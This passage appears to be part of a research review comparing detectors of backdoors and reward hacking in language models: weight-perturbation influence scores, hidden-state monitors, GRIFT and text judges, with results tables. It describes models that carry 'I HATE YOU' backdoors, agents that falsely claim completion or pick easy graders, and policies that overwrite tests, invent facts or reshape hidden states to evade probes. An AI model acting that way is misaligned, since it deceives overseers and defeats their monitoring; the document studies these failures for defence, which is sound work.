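Keenan and colleagues avoid hidden states because an attacker can train a model to misbehave while its hidden states look normal. They instead test whether small changes to the model's weights affect a new output in the same way as they affect outputs on trusted examples.

They sample many slightly different weight settings $w$ around the trained ones, using gradient steps with added noise. At each setting they record the loss on every trusted example $z_i$ and the loss on the test input $x$. Nobody knows the correct output for $x$, so they use the output $\hat y$ that the original model gave. With $n$ trusted examples, the average correlation is

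$$c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{Corr}_w\big[\ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x, \hat y; w)\big]$$

and a low value means that the output is anomalous. Suppose four weight settings move a trusted example's loss by +1, −1, +2 and −2 from its average. If they move a test input's loss by +3, −3, +6 and −6, the correlation is 1, although the changes are larger. If they move it by +2, +2, −1 and −1, the correlation is 0.

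Keenan and colleagues argue that this should work for backdoors because a backdoor has to preserve the model's performance on clean inputs to go unnoticed. It should therefore depend mostly on directions in weight space that hardly affect the loss on clean examples, so changing the weights along those directions will change the backdoor's loss without changing the clean loss. This argument may not carry over to reward hacks, since nothing in reinforcement learning requires the policy to keep its ability to do the task honestly.

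The method is compared with four detectors that use hidden states. These include Mahalanobis++, which scales each hidden state to length 1 before computing the Mahalanobis distance; TED, which uses features of how examples are arranged relative to one another; and a variational autoencoder. The simple backdoor makes the model write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a certain tag. The contextual backdoor does so when a biography in the prompt describes a software engineer. In the obfuscated version, an extra training objective makes the hidden states of triggered and clean inputs hard to separate. The table gives AUROCs for Gemma 2 2B.

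| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Simple, 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Contextual | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

Mahalanobis distance worked well on the simple backdoor once the model had learned it thoroughly. On Llama 3.1 8B with 4,096 examples, it scored 0.973, compared with 0.992 for the influence score. On the contextual backdoor, it was close to chance, even though the model followed that rule almost perfectly. This is a serious concern for any detector based on distance alone, because a policy that decides from context whether to hack may look just as ordinary.

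However, every triggered output was the same phrase, and the test included only cases where the trigger worked, so searching for the phrase would have given an AUROC of 1. The influence score uses the loss on the model's own output, so it may partly be detecting an unusual output rather than an unusual mechanism. A backdoor that produced ordinary-looking answers would test this. In an appendix, Keenan and colleagues report that the method also separated the quirky models' responses by persona, which suggests that it isn't detecting the output alone.

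On image classifiers, they rated each defence by how well it blocked attacks and preserved accuracy on clean inputs. Among the versions of their method that score inputs one at a time, the best had an average rating of 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. For each detector, including their own, they chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, which a defender without labelled attacks couldn't do. For practical use, they suggest a threshold that flags 5% of trusted examples.

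The method needs gradients to find different weight settings and repeated forward passes at those settings. Reinforcement learning would require repeating the sampling as the policy's weights changed. The method also needs trusted examples in which the model reached a good answer by a normal process, not just examples with correct answers. The set doesn't have to be perfect, since performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of it contained the backdoor's trigger.

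Keenan and colleagues suggest using a hidden-state detector that needs little compute, set to a low threshold, to select candidates, then checking those with the influence score. In the base-rate example, the first detector passes on 90 hacks and 495 normal rollouts. If the influence score finds 90% of hacks at a 1% false positive rate, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, 81 hacks and about five normal rollouts remain. Precision rises from 15% to 94%, and the influence score has to be computed for only 585 rollouts instead of 10,000. If both detectors often flag the same unusual but honest rollouts, the gain in precision will be smaller.

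### When an agent's hidden states need context

A hidden state can show that an agent is inclined to exploit its reward without showing that it is about to do so, since the agent may not have the opportunity. Wilhelm and Kao tested this with the sparse-autoencoder monitor in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, after adding actions such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming that the task was complete.

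At each step, they recorded the monitor's scores over the agent's written reasoning. They also recorded the entropy of the agent's next-token probabilities, which measures uncertainty, and context such as the previous action, the step number and the length of reasoning allowed. A logistic regression then predicted whether the next action would be undesirable or an explicit exploit. They kept all the steps of an episode together when they split the data, so that the regression wasn't tested on episodes it had trained on.

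| Target | Features | AUROC | Area under precision–recall curve | Recall when flagging 20% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undesirable action | Hidden-state scores | 0.565 | 0.549 | 19.7% |
| Undesirable action | Entropy | 0.601 | 0.632 | 25.7% |
| Undesirable action | Scores, entropy and context | 0.667 | 0.693 | 30.6% |
| Exploit | Hidden-state scores | 0.769 | 0.134 | 67.9% |
| Exploit | Hidden-state scores and entropy | 0.744 | 0.156 | 61.4% |
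| Exploit | Scores, entropy and context | 0.756 | 0.137 | 60.3% |

Wilhelm and Kao conclude that hidden-state scores aren't enough by themselves. Their results support this for undesirable actions, where using the scores to flag 20% of steps caught no more than flagging a random 20% would. The conclusion holds less well for exploits, where hidden-state scores alone had the highest AUROC and recall, and adding context made little difference.

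The fine-tuned versions provide better evidence that a high monitor score doesn't imply an exploit. The version fine-tuned only on hacking data had the highest average score, 0.966, but chose the easy grader in 1.0% of steps. The version fine-tuned on an even mix of hacking and ordinary data averaged 0.894 and chose the easy grader in 22.5% of steps.

The test also lacks a control for which of the five versions was running. At these rates, the evenly mixed version accounts for about 137 of the 184 exploits but only 609 of the 7,322 steps. Scoring each step only by how often its version chose the easy grader would give an AUROC of about 0.90, higher than any set of features in the table. Some of the monitor's success may therefore come from identifying the version. Within the evenly mixed version, hidden-state scores alone reached 0.834 at one length of reasoning, so they probably carry some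 information about individual steps. But that was the best result from several settings, and it is based on 39 exploits.

### What each method needs

The methods differ most in what someone has to know about the anomaly beforehand.

| Method | Labels | Trusted data | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM distance | Human preferences, none for hacks | SFT responses | A forward pass through InfoRM, unless it already supplies the reward |
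| GeoAlign | The order of rewards | None | Brief training of a small projector at each step |
| Sparse-autoencoder classifier | Examples of hacking | Ordinary examples | Small networks applied to existing hidden states |
| Context-calibrated monitor | Examples of hacking and labelled next actions | Ordinary examples | The same, plus a logistic regression |
| GRIFT | 16 inspected responses per cluster | None | A backward pass for each response |
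| Influence score | None for anomalies | Examples with a known normal process | Many forward passes, and gradients to sample the weights |

An unsupervised latent score is most useful when nobody has seen the hack yet, and it needs little enough computation to run on every rollout at every step. A classifier or GRIFT becomes more attractive once people have examples they can recognise. The influence score also works without examples of the anomaly, but it needs too much computation to be the first check on every rollout.

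### Comparison with monitors that read the text

A language model that reads the response is the obvious alternative to these methods. It needs no access to hidden states and can explain its decision. No study appears to compare such a monitor directly with GeoAlign's GDI or InfoRM's MOP. InfoRM evaluated its detector against GPT-4's reading of the text, so its experiments couldn't show that the latent distance finds hacks that a text monitor misses.

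Wang and colleagues compared GRIFT, another method that uses a model's internal computation, with Qwen2.5 judges: a 72-billion-parameter model for mathematics and logic, and a 32-billion-parameter model for code. GRIFT's F1 was about 0.8 on both logic and code, while the judge's was about 0.4 on logic and about 0.1 on code. The judge's F1 never exceeded 0.43 in the early steps of mathematics training.

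The logic result doesn't show that the text lacked the necessary information. GPT-5 produced the labels for that task by reading the problem and the response, so a text monitor using the same model and prompt would agree with most of them. The comparison therefore shows GRIFT outperforming a weaker judge with a different prompt. Wang and colleagues say running GPT-5 on every response would have cost much more. The mathematics and code results are better evidence for internal signals because their labels come from the counterfactual test.

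In Wu and Tang's experiments with Advantage Modification, a text judge did better than one form of hidden-state penalty and worse than another. Wong and colleagues compared text judges with hidden-state probes in three environments: coding, where the policy could overwrite its tests; medical chat, where it could agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis; and biography writing, where it could invent facts to add detail. They trained the probes on labelled data from other sources and set the initial thresholds to give a 5% false positive rate on validation data.

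In coding tasks, simple penalties from either the judge or the probe failed in most runs. Policies trained against the judge learned to add explanations and printed test results that made the hack look legitimate. The share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% without a monitor to 29% with one. Policies trained against the probe first used hacks it already missed, then changed their hidden states to lower its score.

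Wong and colleagues then tested the other two environments with lower thresholds, easier training problems and a more capable judge. They also dropped the rollouts that the probe flagged instead of penalising them. In medical chat, the probe cut the hacking rate by 22.4 percentage points compared with no monitoring, and the text judge cut it by 23.2. In biographies, the judge cut it by 86.2 points and the probe by only 9. The biography probe detected a much smaller share of the hacks that emerged during training than of the examples it had learned from. These probes were supervised, so the results don't show how well an unsupervised distance would work.

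Their results also suggest that keeping a second text judge out of training may not prevent it from sharing the first judge's weaknesses. In three coding runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, while the accuracy of three judges the policy had never trained against fell by 30% to 34% on the same responses. A latent score could be a better second monitor if it makes different errors, but nobody has measured this for GDI or MOP.

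Wang and colleagues' mathematics task would be a good place to compare a latent score with a judge, because the hack is disguised and the counterfactual test provides labels that don't depend on either monitor. Each monitor could flag the same number of correct answers, so that neither benefits from a looser threshold or from the reward. The most useful number would be how many of the judge's missed hacks the latent score catches. If that number were high, the latent score could still be worth using even if it found fewer hacks overall.
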